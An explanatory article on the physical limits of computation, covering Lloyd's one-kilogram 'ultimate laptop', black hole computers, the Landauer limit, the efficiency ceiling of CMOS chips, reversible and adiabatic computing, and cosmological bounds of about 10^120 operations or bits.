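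Lloyd's paper also calculates the rate separately, from the electrical force between charged particles. Two such particles can use this force to carry out a logical operation in about 215 times the time light takes to travel between them, whatever the distance. In a litre with 10²⁵ nuclei, neighbours are about half a nanometre apart, so an operation takes about 3×10⁻¹⁶ seconds. The resulting rate is within a factor of about three of the assumed one.

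The solid machine has about two million times less memory than the ultimate laptop. Lloyd's later Edge talk, *The Computational Universe*, makes the same comparison in round numbers, with 10³⁰ bits for a nuclear fireball and 10²⁴ for one bit per atom. Lloyd expects the memory limit to be easier to approach than the speed limit. He told Johnson that a computer could get "quite close" to it without a thermonuclear explosion, though a factor of two million is a large gap by ordinary standards. Single atoms and nuclei already store bits in quantum computers, whereas nothing yet converts a computer's mass into usable energy.

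The solid machine also needs less parallelism, because each bit flips about 300,000 times while light crosses its one-litre volume, compared with almost 10¹⁰ times in the ultimate laptop.

Data transfer would still be a serious problem. Reading 10²³ bits one after another at 10¹² bits per second would take about 3,000 years, and the full memory is a hundred times larger. So the machine would need an enormous number of connections working at once.

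Errors would be an even tighter constraint than in the ultimate laptop, because a cool object loses heat slowly. If the solid machine can lose 100 watts to a room at about 27 °C, then by the Landauer limit it can erase at most 3.5×10²² bits per second. At 10⁴⁰ operations per second, it could make no more than one error in about 3×10¹⁷ operations. The rate of 10⁴⁰ operations per second is therefore also an upper limit, although it requires no exotic physics.

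### Compressing the computer

Compressing the one-kilogram computer lets signals cross it in less time but doesn't change its maximum speed. Its memory decreases because particles in a smaller box have fewer possible states. Each remaining bit then has more energy and flips faster.

This faster flipping cancels most of the gain. For a box of radiation, both the memory and the time per flip shrink with the three-quarter power of the width, while the time to cross the box shrinks in direct proportion to the width. The number of flips per crossing therefore falls only with the fourth root of the width. Compressing the machine from 10 centimetres to a thousandth of a millimetre, a factor of 100,000, reduces this number only about 18-fold, to roughly 5×10⁸. To make the machine fully serial, an engineer would have to compress it into a black hole, which Lloyd notes is far beyond any known technology.

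One kilogram becomes a black hole at a radius of

2Gm/c² = 1.485×10⁻²⁷ metres

where G is the gravitational constant. This is about two trillionths of the radius of a proton. Physicists know the entropy of a black hole even though they have no complete theory of what happens inside. It depends on the area of the horizon, the boundary from which nothing returns. Measured in squares whose sides are one Planck length (1.616×10⁻³⁵ metres), the horizon of this black hole has an area of 1.06×10¹⁷. The entropy is a quarter of that number times k, and dividing by k ln 2 gives 3.8×10¹⁶ bits. This is 4.8 petabytes, which would fit on about 200 large hard drives today.

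This memory is the maximum the Bekenstein bound allows for the hole's energy and radius. For a given energy and size, more bits mean less energy per bit and therefore slower flips, which give signals more time to cross the computer between operations and so make it more serial. The bound on memory therefore also limits how serial a computer can be, and a black hole reaches that limit. To a distant observer, each bit takes about 7×10⁻³⁵ seconds to flip, while a signal takes only 1.6×10⁻³⁵ seconds to travel around the horizon to the far side, so every bit can influence every other bit within a single operation.

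| | Radiation in one litre | Ordinary matter in one litre | Black hole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per second | 5.4×10⁵⁰ | 10⁴⁰ | 5.4×10⁵⁰ |
| Memory in bits | 2.1×10³¹ | 10²⁵ | 3.8×10¹⁶ |
| Time per flip | 4×10⁻²⁰ s | 10⁻¹⁵ s | 7×10⁻³⁵ s |
| Time for a signal to cross | 3×10⁻¹⁰ s | 3×10⁻¹⁰ s | 1.6×10⁻³⁵ s |
| Flips per crossing | about 10¹⁰ | about 3×10⁵ | 0.2 |

### How long a black hole computer would last

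Stephen Hawking showed in the 1970s that black holes give off radiation and slowly lose mass. Smaller ones are hotter and evaporate faster. Lloyd estimates that a one-kilogram black hole would radiate away all its energy in about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds and could perform about 10³² operations in that time. The solid computer, at 10⁴⁰ operations per second, would perform as many in ten nanoseconds and remain intact.

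The lifetime depends on how many kinds of particle the black hole can emit, since each kind carries away energy. Lloyd assumes between 10 and 100 kinds. The real number at such a high temperature is probably larger, so he treats 10³² operations as an upper limit. Reilly and Lloyd use the standard formula for a hole that emits only light, which gives a one-kilogram hole about 8×10⁻¹⁷ seconds, several hundred times longer than Lloyd's estimate.

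A heavier black hole would last longer, since its lifetime grows with the cube of its mass. Its operations per second grow in proportion to its mass, so the total number of operations over its lifetime grows with the fourth power of the mass. But a black hole with the mass of the Sun would take about 2×10⁶⁷ years to evaporate. Reilly and Lloyd point out that only quite small black holes could deliver a result within a human lifetime.

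### Programming it and reading the answer

In principle, a user could program a black hole by choosing the exact state of the matter that forms it. The hole would transform this information, and the answer would come out in subtle correlations within the Hawking radiation. This works only if the radiation carries the information that went in, and according to Hawking's original calculation it doesn't.

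In his 2001 talk, Lloyd described a bet on this question between Hawking, who thought the information was lost, and the physicist John Preskill, who thought it came out. Lloyd said he did not know who was right. Hawking conceded in 2004, but a full account of how the information escapes, and how the hole transforms what falls in, would need a theory of quantum gravity. A one-kilogram black hole could pass through at most 5.4×10⁵⁰ distinguishable states per second, but without such a theory, nobody knows whether those changes could be used to run a chosen program.

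In 2025, Reilly and Lloyd calculated how much of a black hole's energy is free energy, meaning energy available to do work. A system's free energy is its total energy minus its temperature times its entropy. For a black hole of mass M, the temperature is inversely proportional to M and the entropy is proportional to M², so their product is proportional to M and equals exactly Mc²/2. Half of the energy is therefore free, and the other half is heat that drives the random radiation. For one kilogram, the free half is 4.5×10¹⁶ joules. If logic could use only this half, the maximum speed would fall by half to 2.7×10⁵⁰ operations per second, a minor reduction at this scale.

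The same paper gives two reasons to doubt that anyone could use this energy for a chosen calculation. One is that errors would have to be very rare. Over its lifetime, a black hole performs far more operations than it has bits of memory, and it has nowhere else to record its errors. Reilly and Lloyd conclude that the error rate per operation must be below roughly the square of the Planck mass (2.2×10⁻⁸ kilograms) divided by the square of the hole's mass. For one kilogram, this allows about one error in 2×10¹⁵ operations. Lloyd's earlier rule, which ties the tolerable error rate to the number of flips per crossing, would set almost no limit for a black hole. But that rule assumes bits can leave at the speed of light, whereas a black hole releases them only through its slow evaporation.

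The answer may also be unreadable. The radiation from the first half of the black hole's life is completely random to anyone who collects it. Only after that can an observer begin to extract the result, which requires a joint measurement of all the radiation emitted so far and full knowledge of the hole's internal dynamics. Daniel Harlow, Patrick Hayden and Scott Aaronson have suggested that a black hole scrambles information much as a strong cipher does. Decoding the radiation could then take far more computation than the black hole had performed.

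## Heat, erasure and the limits that bind sooner

Lloyd's one-kilogram computer gives off no heat as long as it makes no errors. Ordinary chips turn nearly all the energy they draw into heat, which limits their speed long before the Margolus–Levitin bound does. A modern transistor loses about 10⁻¹⁶ joules each time it switches. If it switched as fast as the theorem allows for that much energy, once every 1.7×10⁻¹⁸ seconds, it would give off 60 watts. Twelve such transistors would produce about as much heat as an Nvidia H100, which has 80 billion transistors and draws up to 700 watts.

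According to Reilly and Lloyd, John von Neumann suggested in 1949 that every logical operation must give off roughly kT of heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, corrected this in 1961. Only operations that destroy information have to give off heat, and the minimum is kT ln 2 for each bit erased.

### Why erasing a bit gives off heat

*The Physical Limits of Computing* (Frank, 2002) explains how the Landauer limit follows from counting states. The basic laws of physics never merge two states into one, so two distinguishable states of an isolated system always evolve into two distinguishable states.

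Suppose a memory cell holds a 0 or a 1, and its surroundings could be in any of W states. Together they have 2W possible states. To erase the bit, the machine resets the cell to 0 whatever it held before, so the cell now has only one possible state. The total cannot fall below 2W, so the surroundings must now have at least 2W possible states. Their entropy, k times the logarithm of the number of states, has risen by

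k ln 2W − k ln W = k ln 2

Adding this much entropy to surroundings at temperature T takes an amount of heat equal to T times the increase, or kT ln 2. At 300 kelvin (27 °C), this is

1.38×10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 = 2.9×10⁻²¹ joules

A box containing a single gas molecule gives the same result. The molecule's position stores the bit, with the left half meaning 0 and the right half meaning 1. To reset the bit to 0, an operator pushes a piston in from the right until the molecule must be in the left half. The molecule keeps hitting the piston, so halving the volume takes kT ln 2 of work. This energy leaves through the walls as heat.

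Erasing a bit with close to the minimum heat, known as Landauer's limit, has to be done slowly, because faster erasure needs extra work in inverse proportion to the time it takes. In 2012, physicists in Lyon, Augsburg and Kaiserslautern measured the heat from erasing a single bit and confirmed the limit for slow erasure. In 2016, another group flipped a tiny magnet with about 4.2×10⁻²¹ joules, less than 50 per cent above the minimum. A few philosophers of physics still consider the derivation of the limit circular, but most physicists accept it.

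Only some logical operations erase information. A NOT gate erases none, because its input can be worked out from its output. An AND gate that discards its inputs does erase information, because an output of 0 could come from any of three pairs of inputs. If all four pairs are equally likely, the inputs contain 2 bits of information and the output only 0.81, so the gate loses 1.19 bits and must give off at least 3.4×10⁻²¹ joules of heat on average.

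### Two limits with different units

At 300 kelvin, a machine can erase at most 3.5×10²⁰ bits for each joule of heat it gives off. The Margolus–Levitin bound allows 6×10³³ operations per second for each joule of energy a machine holds. The two limits have different units, erasures per joule and operations per second per joule, so dividing one by the other does not show that the heat limit is ten trillion times stricter.

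Erasing information dissipates energy as heat, whereas energy that stays in the machine can keep driving operations. The Landauer limit sets the minimum energy dissipated, which depends on the temperature, and applies only when information is lost. It doesn't set a maximum speed, so a machine with enough power and cooling could erase information faster and faster until it reached some other limit. The Margolus–Levitin bound is the same at every temperature and applies to any change to an orthogonal state, whether or not information is lost.

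A computer that held one joule of energy, ran at the Margolus–Levitin rate and erased one bit in every operation would have to get rid of 1.7×10¹³ watts of heat. Humanity used about 5×10²⁰ joules in 2021, according to Ho and colleagues, an average of 1.6×10¹³ watts. The computer would therefore give off heat slightly faster than the whole world uses energy, and it would need a new joule every 58 femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second).

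The 58 femtoseconds is also the Margolus–Levitin time for a room-temperature bit that holds exactly kT ln 2 of energy, the Landauer minimum. Such a bit could flip about 17 trillion times per second, thousands of times faster than the clock of a present chip. Reliable bits need more energy than this, so the theorem allows them to flip even faster.

### Where the heat in a chip comes from

In CMOS, the standard chip technology, a bit is an electric charge on a small piece of circuit. To store a 1, the chip connects the piece to a power supply at voltage V, and charge flows in. If the circuit's capacitance is C, the supply delivers CV² of energy. Half of it is stored in the circuit, and the resistance of the wires and transistors turns the other half into heat. To store a 0, the chip drains the charge to ground, and the stored half becomes heat as well. With Reilly and Lloyd's figure of 0.1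 femtofarads for the capacitance of a 5-nanometre transistor and a one-volt supply, CV² is 10⁻¹⁶ joules.

| | Heat per operation | Time per operation |
|---|---|---|
| Present transistor | 10⁻¹⁶ J | 10⁻¹⁰ s |
| Physical limit | 2.9×10⁻²¹ J (Landauer, 300 K) | 1.7×10⁻¹⁸ s (Margolus–Levitin, for 10⁻¹⁶ J) |
| Gap | about 35,000 times | about 60 million times |

Chips that erase information cannot fully close the first gap, because heat also makes atoms and electrons jostle at random. In a simple model, the chance that this noise flips a bit protected by an energy barrier E is e^(−E/kT) per operation. With a barrier of only kT ln 2, the chance is one half, which makes the memory useless. If a tenth of an H100's transistors switch in each clock cycle, the chip makes about 1.5×10¹⁹ switches per second. Limiting it to one error a year requires a barrier of about 61 kT, or 2.5×10⁻¹⁹ joules. A conventional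 chip loses that energy, almost 90 times the Landauer limit, as heat at every switch.

Moving data takes even more energy than switching. Ho and colleagues collect typical figures for recent hardware. A 16-bit floating-point operation takes about 150 femtojoules (1.5×10⁻¹³ joules), sending a single bit across the chip takes 600, and fetching one from main memory takes about 5,000. An H100 running at full speed uses about 7×10⁻¹³ joules per 16-bit operation, including all overheads, which would be enough to erase 250 million bits at the Landauer limit.

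### How much better conventional chips can get

In 2023, Ho and colleagues estimated the maximum energy efficiency that CMOS could reach. They considered only digital chips that store bits as electric charge and lose most of the stored energy at every switch, as almost all processors in use do.

Their model adds the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging the wires between them. They assume each switch takes between 3×10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules, and multiply this by the 30 to 3,000 switches that an efficient chip would need for a 4-bit operation. The paper gives kT ln 2 at 300 kelvin as 4×10⁻²¹ joules, which is actually the value of kT, but the ranges are wide enough that the difference doesn't matter. Leakage, the current that flows through a transistor when it is off, matters little at the voltages they consider.

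The wires are harder to improve. Their capacitance per centimetre hardly changed between 2007 and 2022, and Ho and colleagues assume it can fall at most tenfold. Smaller transistors would allow shorter wires. Lowering the voltage would help most, because the energy depends on its square, so going from today's 0.7 volts to 0.1 would cut the energy by a factor of 49. In theory, transistors still work at 0.036 volts, but they would then carry only about four times as much current when on as when off. Ho and colleagues expect the extra circuitry needed to correct the resulting errors to cancel the gain.

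They then drew random values from all these ranges many times. The central estimate is 4.7×10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. The size of a multiplication circuit grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so this corresponds to about 2.9×10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule. The H100 performs 1.4×10¹², so efficiency could still improve by about 200 times, with a plausible range of 50 to 1,000. At the central estimate, conventional chips would stop improving while the heat per switch, wires included, was still about 250 times the Landauer limit.

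The spread comes from the authors' judgment about what engineers can achieve, so the 200 is much less certain than a physical constant. If every value were at the most favourable end of its range, charging a wire would take 2.5×10⁻²¹ joules. That is below the Landauer limit, and so impossible for a wire that loses a bit each time it is charged. The central estimate is more credible because it doesn't need every value to be favourable at once.

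A 200-fold improvement is nearly eight doublings. The H100 came out in 2022, and later chips have already achieved part of that improvement. In June 2026, IBM announced a "sub-1 nanometer" process, which it expects to reach the market within about five years. The name refers to a generation of technology, not a measured size. The process puts almost 100 billion transistors on a chip the size of a fingernail. Lee (2026), in *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room*, reports that the new chip is up to 70 per cent more energy-efficient than IBM's 2-nanometre chip of 2021, which is about three quarters of one doubling.

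If CMOS chips reached this ceiling and used as much energy in a year as humanity did in 2021, they could perform about 10³⁵ 16-bit operations. Ho and colleagues note that this is about 10 billion times the computation used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model.

### Colder machines

The Landauer limit is proportional to temperature, so a colder computer can erase bits with less heat. Amir (2026), in *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics*, describes a memory bit made from a single whirlpool of current in a superconductor, a material that conducts electricity without resistance. At −269 °C, about 4 kelvin, flipping the bit takes roughly five times the physical minimum energy. If that minimum is the Landauer limit at the bit's own temperature, a flip takes about 2×10⁻²² joules, less than a tenth of the limit at room temperature.

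Refrigeration cancels this advantage. Even a perfect refrigerator moving heat from 4 kelvin to a room at 300 needs so much work that the room receives about 72 times the original heat. The total is then 1.4×10⁻²⁰ joules per flip, five times the Landauer limit at room temperature. The bit's makers claim that, without counting refrigeration, it uses about a million times less energy than today's chips. With a perfect refrigerator, its advantage over a transistor that loses 10⁻¹⁶ joules falls to about 7,000 times, and real refrigerators need several times more power. Cooling helps designers use superconductors and reduce noise, but the total energy needed to erase a bit depends on the temperature of the place where its heat ends up.

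### Computing without erasing

The remaining way past the Landauer limit is to compute without erasing information. Sandia News' *Stretching the thermodynamic limits of HPC efficiency*, from a US national laboratory, predicts that supercomputer efficiency gains will soon slow and argues that further progress will require reversible computing. In a reversible computer, every step preserves enough information to be run backwards.

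Reversible logic gates are easy to design. Toffoli gates, which Lloyd used in his argument, can carry out any calculation, and a second use of the gate undoes the first. But a long calculation made of such gates leaves behind intermediate bits. Erasing them at the end would give off the heat that the gates had avoided, and keeping them would fill the memory.

Charles Bennett, also at IBM, found the solution in 1973. Yves Lecerf had published part of the idea in France ten years earlier, but almost nobody cited his paper. Bennett's machine runs the calculation forwards, copies the answer into blank memory, and then runs the calculation backwards. The backward run returns every intermediate bit to its original value without erasing it. Works in Progress' *Computers of the future* compares this to a hiker who walks back along the trail, removing every trace. Copying the answer into memory that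 is known to be blank loses no information either. The machine ends up with the question and the answer, and it has to give off the heat of erasure only if the user later erases one of them.

This doubles the number of steps, and the machine still has to hold the whole trail midway through the run. Bennett later showed how to save memory by working in segments. The machine keeps a checkpoint at the end of some segments and uncomputes earlier checkpoints as soon as it can. In one version, a calculation of 1,024 segments needs room for only 11 checkpoints, but the machine has to run 59,049 segments forwards or backwards, about 58 times the original work. Other versions use more memory and less time. Reilly and Lloyd write that Bennett's method increases the memory by only a constant factor. This understates the increase for any version with a practical running time, because the number of checkpoints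 grows slowly with the length of the calculation.

### Paying in speed

A chip built from reversible gates saves almost nothing if it charges and drains its circuits abruptly, because most of its heat comes from the rush of current. It also has to raise and lower the voltage gradually, which engineers call adiabatic operation. If the voltage rises over a time t, and t is long compared with RC (the circuit's resistance times its capacitance), the loss is about

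CV² × RC/t

instead of half of CV². The rest of the energy flows back to the power supply when the voltage falls. With t equal to ten times RC, the loss is a fifth of the usual amount, and doubling t halves it again.

Adiabatic chips need reversible logic because energy can flow back only if the circuit has somewhere to send it. *RENESIS* (2026), which describes a design tool that converts ordinary circuits into reversible ones, explains that charge can leave a circuit along a conducting path only if the logic un-computes the bit that the charge represents. If the bit is discarded instead, the chip loses the full switching energy, something like 10⁻¹⁶ joules per bit, which is tens of thousands of times the Landauer limit. Reversible logic can therefore save energy today, decades before anyone builds a conventional transistor near that limit.

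Published accounts differ on how much energy a chip saves by running more slowly. *RENESIS* describes energy as falling roughly in proportion to speed, while Hannah Earley, a co-founder of the London company Vaire Computing, told FirstPrinciples that halving the clock speed cuts the energy to a quarter. Both are right, because halving the speed halves both the energy per operation and the number of operations per second, so the chip's power falls to a quarter. Two chips running at half speed therefore do the work of the original using half the power. Quanta Magazine (2025) describes AI as the most promising use because AI calculations already run on many processors at once.

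But the extra chips could cost more than the electricity they save. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and its electricity over five years at about $3,000. If a reversible version cost the same and ran at half speed, a buyer would spend another $30,000 on a second chip to save $1,500 in electricity. The second chip would be easier to justify if chips sold for closer to what they cost to make, or if a data centre could not get more power at any price. Leakage also limits how far a designer can slow the chip down, because transistors leak current all the time and so waste more energy during a slower operation.

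Reversible circuits also need extra wires, extra working bits and time for un-computing. *RENESIS* calculates for each circuit whether the recovered energy is worth this overhead. The best candidates are repetitive calculations that keep the hardware busy.

### Reversible chips up to 2026

Engineers have known for decades that reversible chips work. Between 1996 and 1999, Frank and other graduate students at MIT designed and tested four of them, including a memory chip and Pendulum, a complete, fully adiabatic 12-bit processor.

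DeBenedictis (2026), in *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic*, counts about a dozen research programmes that have made adiabatic CMOS chips. Many of the chips performed as expected, but none became a commercial product. DeBenedictis compares the field's history to an infinite loop in which sponsors keep paying for the same milestone.

According to the analysis, the failure comes mainly from the power supply. A reversible chip moves about as much energy through its circuits as a conventional one, but it saves energy by storing it between steps for reuse. The energy is usually stored in an inductor, a coil that forms a resonator with the chip and passes the energy back and forth. The share of energy a resonator loses in each cycle is about 2π/Q, where Q is its quality factor. With a Q of 100, the loss is 6 per cent, but with a Q of 10 it is more than half. Coils small enough to fit on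 a chip have too much resistance, so much of the energy saved in the logic is lost in the power supply.

Vaire's first test chip, Ice River, combines reversible logic and a resonator on one chip. According to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*, it used about 30 percent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation. Frank, who now works for Vaire, calls it the first chip to combine the two features, and DeBenedictis, who runs a different company, considers it much closer to practical use than any predecessor. The computation was modest because, as Earley explains in eeNews Europe's *Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit to recycle 50 of energy*, the team concentrated on the resonator and kept the logic simple, with shift registers (rows of memory cells that pass bits along) and adders. The company designed its second chip to concentrate on logic and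 to compete with ordinary chips on performance, power and area.

A 30 per cent saving is about half a doubling in efficiency, which conventional chips have achieved in less than a year and a half at their average pace since 2000. The test is good evidence that a chip can recycle energy with a built-in supply. But we can learn little from it about whether a reversible processor can overtake conventional ones, because a full processor has far more wiring and irregular logic than an adder.

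DeBenedictis proposes to replace the coils with superconducting inductors that store energy in the motion of the charge carriers instead of in a magnetic field. These store more energy per square millimetre and lose very little of it. The calculations suggest that one layer of them could power a reversible version of Horse Ridge, a chip that controls quantum computers and gives off up to 165 milliwatts at 4 kelvin, where heat is especially hard to remove. A reversible version of an AI processor such as Nvidia's B200 would need hundreds of layers, so AI hardware is far beyond what the proposal could power with available parts. The method is promising for small, cold circuits, but nobody has yet built such a system.

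### Errors bring the heat back

Meier and Yamasaki (2023), in *Energy-Consumption Advantage of Quantum Computation*, divide a computer's energy use into three parts. The first is the energy that gates put into the bits or take out of them, which adds up to zero over a complete cycle because the machine returns to its starting state. The second is the energy lost to friction, resistance and other effects in controlling the gates. These losses can be large in practice, but physicists know of no minimum above zero for each operation. The third is the energy needed to reset the memory for the next task, and the Landauer limit sets a minimum for it.

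Noise also adds resets during the calculation, because correcting an error leaves a record of the error in the machine, as in Lloyd's one-kilogram computer. The record is random, so running the calculation backward cannot remove it. The machine has to erase it, which releases at least the Landauer minimum of heat, or gradually run out of memory.

If each operation goes wrong with a small probability ε, the record grows by about ε log₂(1/ε) bits per operation. The logarithm is there because the machine has to know where the error happened. With one error in a million operations, for example, identifying the faulty one takes about 20 bits. The exact formula adds a little more, and at 300 kelvin it gives these minimum costs:

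| Errors per operation | Bits to erase per operation | Operations per joule of heat |
|---|---|---|
| A conventional chip that erases one bit each time | 1 | 3.5×10²⁰ |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.011 | 3×10²² |
| 1 in a million | 2.1×10⁻⁵ | 1.6×10²⁵ |
| 1 in a trillion | 4.1×10⁻¹¹ | 8×10³⁰ |

Keeping the record only postpones the problem. At one error per trillion operations, a spare memory of a trillion bits (125 gigabytes) would fill after 2.4×10²² operations. An H100, at about 1.5×10¹⁹ switches per second, would reach that number in less than half an hour.

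So the heat from a reversible computer still grows in proportion to the number of operations. For ordinary bits, however, correcting errors can produce very little heat, because a designer can make errors extremely rare. In the simple model of noise above, raising the energy barrier by 10 kT reduces the error rate about 22,000-fold. A conventional chip would lose that extra energy at every switch, but a reversible one can reuse it. In any reversible chip that engineers could build soon, friction and leakage would produce far more heat than error correction.

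Quantum computers can avoid less of the heat from erasure, because their errors also come from slightly inaccurate gates, which a higher energy barrier does not prevent. A good two-qubit gate today fails about once in a thousand times. At that rate, the minimum heat is only about 90 times lower than for a machine that erases a bit in every operation. The actual heat is higher, because error correction uses many extra qubits that the machine has to measure and reset repeatedly. Meier and Yamasaki include the energy used for error correction and still prove that a quantum computer can use exponentially less energy than any classical one on a particular problem, finding a hidden pattern in a black-box function. A classical machine has to query the black box so many times that erasing the answers alone takes more energy than the whole quantum calculation.

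No machine with an error rate above zero can compute forever on a fixed supply of energy. But if a machine made one error in a trillion operations and lost no energy in other ways, one joule would be enough for as many operations as the H100's transistors perform in 18,000 years.

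## How much computation the reachable universe allows

The Margolus–Levitin bound limits how many operations a machine can perform per second, but not the total. A machine that held a single joule forever could perform infinitely many operations. A finite amount of energy therefore gives a finite total only if there is a second limit, either on the time available or on the energy the machine dissipates.

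Physicists have used two kinds of physical limit to estimate how much computation the universe allows. A limit on how fast operations can happen gives about 10¹²⁰ operations since the Big Bang, and a limit on energy dissipation gives about 10¹²⁰ bits for the whole of the future. The two figures are not directly comparable, because one counts operations and the other counts bits, over different periods.

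### What the universe could have computed so far

Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe* (2002), asked how many operations all the matter in the universe could have performed up to now. If the universe has existed for a time t, light has travelled a distance of roughly ct, so the matter that could have influenced us fills a volume of about (ct)³. With a density of ρ, this matter has an energy of ρc² × (ct)³. Lloyd ignores factors such as 2 and π, so the maximum rate is simply this energy divided by ħ. Running at that rate for the whole time t gives

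operations ≈ ρc⁵t⁴/ħ

If the universe is 13.8 billion years old and has a density of 2.7×10⁻²⁷ kilograms per cubic metre (less than the mass of two hydrogen atoms), the region contains about 6×10⁵¹ kilograms of matter, equivalent to 5×10⁶⁸ joules of energy. The formula then gives 2×10¹²⁰ operations, which Lloyd rounds to 10¹²⁰.

The universe is close to its critical density, at which it expands just fast enough never to collapse. This density is roughly 1/Gt², so the formula becomes (t/t_P)², where t_P is the Planck time, 5.4×10⁻⁴⁴ seconds. Evaluated as written, this gives 6×10¹²¹, because it leaves out more numerical factors. The total grows as t² because an older universe has had longer to compute and more matter is in view.

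The first moments of the universe add little to the total number of operations. The early universe consisted mostly of radiation, and the energy in a given expanding region rises without limit further back in time. But the possible rate of computing at time t after the beginning grows only as 1/√t, so the total stays finite. Lloyd estimates that inflation, a proposed burst of very rapid expansion at the start, allowed only about 10²⁰ operations, give or take twelve orders of magnitude.

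Lloyd estimates the memory using the same method as for the one-kilogram computer. Turning all the matter into radiation would give the largest possible number of states, enough to store about 10⁹⁰ bits. If gravity can store information too, the maximum could be as high as 10¹²⁰ bits, but a reliable figure would need a quantum theory of gravity.

Computers built by humans have used very little of this. Lloyd generously estimated that they performed about 10³¹ operations in the two years up to 2002, assuming a billion computers, each with a billion clock cycles per second and 100,000 operations per cycle. If each transistor switch counts as one operation, about 21,000 Nvidia H100s could perform that many in a year.

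Lloyd gives three readings of the number 10¹²⁰:

- It is the most that any computer could have done so far, even one built from all the matter in the universe.
- It is the least that a quantum computer would have to do to simulate the universe's whole history.
- It is the number of operations the universe has actually performed, if one regards the universe as a computer.

The first reading is sound for digital machines. Lloyd considers the second equally uncontroversial, but it seems too strong. Nearly all the energy in the calculation is rest mass, which causes no measurable change unless the matter is converted into another form of energy. A simulation could therefore leave rest mass out and avoid most of the operations.

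Lloyd calls the third reading controversial. It counts an operation each time some part of the universe rotates by 90 degrees in the space of quantum states. Most of these "operations" are protons, neutrons and electrons moving and interacting, so the universe would mainly be computing its own behaviour.

### How much energy a civilisation could collect

Lloyd's method gives no limit for the future, because the time available could be infinite. *Universal Limits on Computation* (Krauss and Starkman, 2004) derives one from the accelerating expansion of the universe.

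They assume that a cosmological constant, an energy of empty space whose density never changes, causes the acceleration. Distances between galaxies then eventually grow exponentially, at a rate H. Anything beyond the horizon, which is c/H or about 14 billion light years away, recedes faster than light, and no signal it sends from there can ever reach us.

A civilisation could collect energy by sending self-copying machines in all directions at almost the speed of light. The machines would convert the matter they find into radiation, perhaps by making tiny black holes that evaporate almost at once, and beam it home. Radiation sent from more than halfway to the horizon would never arrive, because the expansion of the universe would carry it away, so the civilisation could draw on only one eighth of the volume inside the horizon. The expansion would also stretch the returning radiation, which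 reduces its energy. Krauss and Starkman put this loss at another factor of eight, so the civilisation would receive 1/64 of the energy of the matter inside the horizon, or about 3.5×10⁶⁷ joules.

This figure is approximate. Adding up the losses with the paper's own formula for the stretching gives almost three times as much energy. Krauss and Starkman also find that the total roughly doubles when they account for expansion that is not yet fully exponential. Neither correction matters much to a final result of around 10¹²⁰.

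### The cheapest possible bit

A horizon of this kind gives off faint thermal radiation, much as a black hole does. Its temperature is

T = ħH/2πk ≈ 2.7×10⁻³⁰ kelvin

Space will eventually cool to 2.7×10⁻³⁰ kelvin and no further. A computer could be colder only if it ran a refrigerator, which would use energy. At that temperature, the Landauer limit, kT ln 2, is about 2.6×10⁻⁵³ joules per bit. Dividing the 3.5×10⁶⁷ joules by the energy per bit gives 1.35×10¹²⁰ bits. Krauss and Starkman treat this as the most information anyone could ever process, and use it to argue that Moore's law must end within 600 years.

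Calculating the largest entropy that the collected energy could have at the horizon's temperature gives the same number. This isn't an independent check, because both calculations divide the same energy by the same temperature.

Krauss and Starkman use the Margolus–Levitin theorem only in a second scenario, not in their central result. In this scenario, the machines compute where they are and send home only the answers. This avoids losing energy on the way back, but the machines have a deadline after which their answers can no longer arrive. A machine a tenth of the way to the horizon has about 31 billion years, one a quarter of the way has 15 billion, and one halfway has none. Krauss and Starkman multiply the energy at each distance by the Margolus–Levitin rate and the time left, then add up the results. They put the total at about a sixth of the central figure, though their formulas give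 closer to a ninth, or 1.6×10¹¹⁹ operations.

The figures of 10¹²⁰ operations in the past and 10¹²⁰ bits in the future match because the calculations behind them are similar. The future figure comes from dividing an energy by kT. The horizon's temperature T is proportional to ħH, so this is much like dividing the energy by ħ and multiplying by 1/H, which is close to the present age of the universe. Lloyd's calculation of past operations also divides an energy by ħ and multiplies by the age. The energies differ by only about one order of magnitude, and the numerical factors make up the difference.

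### What reversible computing would change

The limit of 1.35×10¹²⁰ bits applies to erasures. A computer that held all 3.5×10⁶⁷ joules could perform 2×10¹⁰¹ operations per second under the Margolus–Levitin bound. At that rate, it would reach 1.35×10¹²⁰ operations after about 200 billion years, and it could continue past that number if it erased nothing.

A reversible computer still has to erase the record of its errors. At one error per trillion operations, the same energy would allow about 3×10¹³⁰ operations, which would take at least 5×10²¹ years. A lower error rate would raise the total further, so 10¹²⁰ is not a universal limit on operations.

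In *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (2000), Krauss and Starkman argue that reversible computing can't provide an endless supply of new thoughts. A civilisation with finite matter has finite memory, so it must erase old data to make room for new observations. A finite system also has only a finite number of states, and a machine that erased nothing would eventually just reshuffle the same data.

This second argument proves that the number of *different* calculations is finite, but the limit is extremely high. A memory of only 400 bits has 2.6×10¹²⁰ possible states, so a reversible computer with that much memory could pass through more states than Krauss and Starkman's total before repeating itself. Errors and the slow decay of the machine's material would stop it long before then.

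### Dyson's scheme for endless thought

In 1979, the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed a way for a society to think infinitely many thoughts with a finite amount of energy, by thinking more and more slowly as the universe cooled. Astronomers did not find that the universe's expansion was accelerating until almost two decades later.

Dyson assumed that a mind depends on its structure, not its material. A copy of a creature with every energy and the surrounding temperature reduced tenfold would then have the same experiences at a tenth of the speed. Freese and Kinney, in *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe* (2002), connect this with quantum speed limits. A system with an energy of about kT needs a time of roughly ħ/kT to change its state, so a mind at a lower temperature must run more slowly.

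Each thought also takes a tenth of the energy at a tenth of the temperature. Since thoughts come ten times more slowly, the power falls a hundredfold. In general, the number of thoughts per second is proportional to T, and the power is proportional to T².

Suppose the society lets its temperature fall with time as 1/tᵖ. Its thoughts per second then fall as 1/tᵖ and its power as 1/t²ᵖ. Over infinite time, each of these adds up to a finite total if it falls faster than 1/t, and to an infinite total otherwise. With p = 3/4, for example, the society has infinitely many thoughts but uses a finite amount of energy.

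This simple version fails because of waste heat. Dyson showed that the heat a body can radiate falls at least as fast as T³ at very low temperatures. The heat the society produces falls only as T², so below some temperature it exceeds what the society can radiate.

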